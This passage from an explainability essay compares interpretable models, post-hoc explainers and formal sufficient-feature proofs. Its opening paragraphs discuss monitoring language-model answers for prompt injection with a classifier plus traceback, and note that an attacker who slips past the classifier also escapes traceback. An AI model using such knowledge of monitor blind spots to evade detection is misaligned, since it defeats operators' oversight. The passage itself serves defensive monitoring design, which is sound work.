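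The classifier outputs a single score. A score of 0.97 for "following injected instructions" does not identify the passage responsible, so an engineer cannot remove the passage or check whether the alarm was justified. The classifier also learns from known injections and may miss one written in a new style.

The two approaches work well in sequence. If the classifier flags 1% of answers and each traceback takes 64 runs, tracing only the flagged answers adds an average of 0.64 runs per answer, compared with 64 for tracing everything. An attacker who gets past the classifier also avoids the traceback, so the operator should trace a small random sample of unflagged answers as well.

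## Whether interpretable models avoid the problem

An interpretable model is simple enough for people to follow its reasoning without a separate explainer. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such models should replace black boxes wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

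### The case against explaining black boxes

The argument's first premise is that post-hoc explanations are not faithful. An explanation that matched the model on every input could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret scoring tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may not use race itself. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the linear model could have used race as a proxy for them.

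This premise fits explanations that imitate a model, but not all explanations do. A counterfactual describes a single input, and anyone with access to the model can check it. A gradient exactly describes the effect of a tiny change to the input. Rudin separately objects that saliency maps leave out too much. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

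The second premise is that an interpretable model can usually be as accurate as a black box, at least when the features are meaningful. Rudin supports this with the Rashomon set, the set of all models nearly as accurate as the best one. She argues that if a dataset allows many such models, at least one is probably simple. This is plausible but not a proof, since every model in a large set could still be complicated.

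Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend because it doesn't assume that interpretable models can match black boxes in accuracy. Sellers would have to test that case by case.

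Small models also reduce clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

### Does instability come from simplification?

Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that post-hoc explanations are unstable because they approximate a complex function with a simpler one, so no improvement in method can make them stable.

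An explanation method can be unstable even if it doesn't fit a simpler model. The gradient doesn't fit one, yet for the alarm that reports the larger of two readings, it gives all the credit to one reading for one flow and to the other reading for an almost identical flow. TreeSHAP doesn't fit a simpler model either, but in Tolay's experiment XGBoost's top five features changed more than a random forest's.

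Fitting a simpler model can make an explanation more stable. For both flows, a variant of LIME with enough samples and a wide neighbourhood splits the credit almost evenly between the alarm's two readings. Simplification is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for instability.

Leonelli also makes a stronger objection, that someone who challenges a LIME explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, and the model's owner can disown that approximation. This objection doesn't apply to a counterfactual confirmed by running the owner's model.

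### Accuracy on tables, images and text

Rudin's best-known interpretable model predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

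On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. But COMPAS is a weak benchmark, because experts designed it by hand and it might be interpretable if its owner published it. A 2018 credit-scoring contest gives better evidence. FICO asked entrants to build a black box and explain it, but an interpretable model did just as well and won one of the prizes.

The winning model was additive, which means that its score is a sum of separate curves, one per feature:

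$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

People can plot each curve and see how much a feature contributes. Some versions add terms for pairs of features, so that packet size can matter more when the packet rate is high. One of these is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost and random forests.

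Other recent work is more cautious. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models are competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets. However, boosted trees generally beat deep networks on such data, so an additive model that matches a neural network may still be less accurate than the best ensemble. Vidal and Ferry report that finding the best possible tree, instead of growing one greedily, adds a few percentage points of accuracy, but that single trees are still rarely competitive on complex tasks. On Tolay's IoT traffic, a single tree caught about as many attacks as XGBoost but had twice the false alarm rate.

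Models that people call interpretable can also be hard to interpret. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the shapes an EBM learns are often too irregular to check against knowledge of the subject. BAM restricts the shape for each pair of features to a simple bump. On six tabular datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs. Making the shapes readable therefore seems to reduce accuracy slightly.

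For images, Rudin points to prototype networks, which classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. They were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. The comparisons determine the decision, but a deep network still computes how similar the parts are, and a user can't see why it rates two heads as alike.

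For text, there is no comparable substitute. Leonelli accepts that a decision tree cannot replace a large language model, and proposes dividing the work. In a benefits case, the language model would extract facts such as income and residency, and a Bayesian network, an explicit diagram of probabilities that experts have approved, would reason from them. People could challenge the network's reasoning but not the language model's reading of the documents, and Leonelli regards the translation between the two models as unsolved.

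The 2021 article *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that interpretable models cannot adequately represent many real problems. It cites the argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. That argument applies only where the opaque model is measurably better.

### Interpretable models can be unstable too

An interpretable model's reasons are faithful and repeatable, but they can still change abruptly. Under the arrest rules, a man of 20 with four prior offences meets the first rule, so the reason for the prediction is his age and sex. When he turns 21, the prediction stays the same but the reason becomes his prior offences.

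Retraining can change the rules. Suppose a program builds a decision tree from 1,000 flows and starts with whichever feature makes fewer errors. Packet rate makes 100 errors and packet size makes 101. If the next version of the data adds two flows that only packet size classifies correctly, packet rate makes 102 errors, so packet size moves to the top of the tree and everything below it may change too. An examiner could then read two different reasons for the same alert, even though each accurately describes the tree it came from.

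Rudin concedes that a small change to the data can produce a completely different model of similar accuracy, but does not measure how often this happens. This follows from the Rashomon argument, since a dataset that allows many accurate models also allows many sets of reasons. Rudin sees this as an opportunity for experts to choose the model they find clearest, but it is less helpful to an applicant who gets different reasons a few months apart.

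Some measurements show instability in these kinds of models. In Tolay's stability test, which changed the inputs but not the training data, the single tree's attributions for attacks drifted more than those of XGBoost or the random forest. For nearly half of the applicants in the German credit data, Jabbari's 12 decision trees had no common counterfactual within the budget.

Size is another problem. Tolay's tree had a maximum depth of 20, which allows up to about a million leaves. An analyst can follow one path through such a tree but cannot check every path.

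Even a single path through a decision tree can mislead, because it may include redundant conditions, which can be dropped without affecting the guarantee that the prediction holds. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) describe a tree for diagnosing heart disease in which one path tests 19 conditions, at least 10 of them redundant. They also tested much shallower trees, with depths of at most six or eight, and found that on the worst datasets an average of about 60% of the conditions on a path were redundant.

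### Proving which features are enough

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that interpretable models need explaining too, and recommend formal explanations. These are post-hoc explanations that come with a proof. Let $\kappa(x)$ be the class that the model predicts for $x$, and let $v$ be the input to explain. A set of features $S$ is sufficient if

$$\forall x:\; \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \Rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

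If those features keep their current values, the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set.

The arrest rules use three features, so it is possible to check every set for the man of 20 with four prior offences:

| Fixed features | Can the prediction change? | Abductive explanation? |
|---|---|---|
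| None | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes, for a woman with no prior offences | No |
| Sex | Yes, for a man of 40 with no prior offences | No |
| Prior offences | No | Yes |
| Age and sex | No | Yes |
| Age and prior offences | No | No, prior offences are enough |
| Sex and prior offences | No | No, prior offences are enough |
| All three | No | No, prior offences are enough |

There are two correct answers. The usual algorithm starts with all the features fixed and tries to free them one at a time, keeping a feature fixed only if freeing it could change the decision. It keeps only prior offences if it tries age first, but keeps age and sex if it tries prior offences first. A court could truthfully report either answer, so the operator should fix the order in advance.

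The order in which features are tried also affects the length of the explanation. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) explains additive models whose curves are small neural networks. On a credit dataset, with the same model and definition, trying the features in alphabetical order left an average of 12.4 fixed, while starting with those that affected the output least left 3.8.

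Formal explanations can be more stable than gradients when the algorithm checks features in a fixed order. Suppose the two-reading alarm fires above 0.9. Either reading alone is enough to set it off at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), so the algorithm returns the same feature for both flows.

### How long the proof takes

For a neural network, a program called a verifier has to prove that no allowed change to the free features alters the decision. It can do this by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy network that has three inputs between 0 and 1. With only the third input fixed, the predicted class scores at least 37 and the other class at most 22, so the third input alone is a sufficient explanation.

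On larger networks the ranges overlap, and the verifier has to split the problem into many cases. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, found that the time rises sharply as networks grow. These are average times per explanation:

| Model | Data | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees and rule lists | Tables | Fraction of a second | Marques-Silva and Ignatiev |
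| Neural additive models | Three tabular datasets | 36 to 318 s | Bassan and colleagues, 2026 |
| Network with 20 hidden units | Handwritten digits | 21 s | De Palma and colleagues |
| Network with 100 hidden units | Handwritten digits | 48 s | De Palma and colleagues |
| Network with 230,000 hidden units | Handwritten digits | 74 min | De Palma and colleagues |
| Image classifier | Handwritten digits | 2 min | Bassan and colleagues, 2025 |
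| Image classifier | Traffic signs | 2.8 hours | Bassan and colleagues, 2025 |

The rows allow different amounts of change to the free features, so the times are only roughly comparable. The tree and rule-list times come from a 2023 study that ran checks to remove redundant conditions on a laptop. For ensembles, *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) converts a whole forest into a logical formula and lists its sufficient sets. The conversion worked for forests of at least 50 trees on 12 of 19 datasets.

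A formal explanation of a small tree could therefore be ready when an analyst opens an alert, but for most neural networks it is practical only for a later audit. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that for general networks this would probably remain intractable even with an instant solver for NP problems. The 2026 method for additive models avoids this difficulty by ranking features according to how far each alone could push the score towards the other class.

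Time limits weaken the result. De Palma and colleagues ran the usual algorithm on small colour photographs with their largest network. It took seven hours per image and kept an average of 731 of 1,024 pixels, without proving that any of them was needed. Their own version, which labels unresolved pixels "unknown", found 467 pixels that could help change the decision and left 266 unknown in under two hours.

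Sampling is much faster but doesn't prove that an explanation is sufficient. Anchors, a well-known explainer that tests random changes, took about a second or less per image in the 2025 experiments, but at most 25% of its explanations were truly sufficient. That standard is stricter than the one Anchors is designed to meet, which is to find features that are nearly always enough. Sampling also did badly on the additive models. When the researchers checked 1,000 evenly spaced points on each curve instead of using a verifier, they could confirm only 31% of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25% on a home-equity dataset.

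### What the proof leaves open

Most proofs for neural networks let the free features move only a limited distance, so they don't cover an attacker who changes one by more than that. For boosted trees, *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee covers only the predicted class, so the classifier could become far less confident without violating it.

The basic definition also includes impossible inputs. If a classifier flags flows that use TCP and have a TCP header, a formal explanation has to list both features, because the definition allows a TCP flow without a header. Adding the rules of network traffic as constraints would shorten the explanation, but somebody has to write those rules correctly.

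The proof does not rank the features in a set or show that the decision was right. If the arrest rules are unfair to young men, "age and sex" is a provably correct explanation of an unfair decision. The proof also applies to only one version of the model, so the explainer has to start again after retraining.
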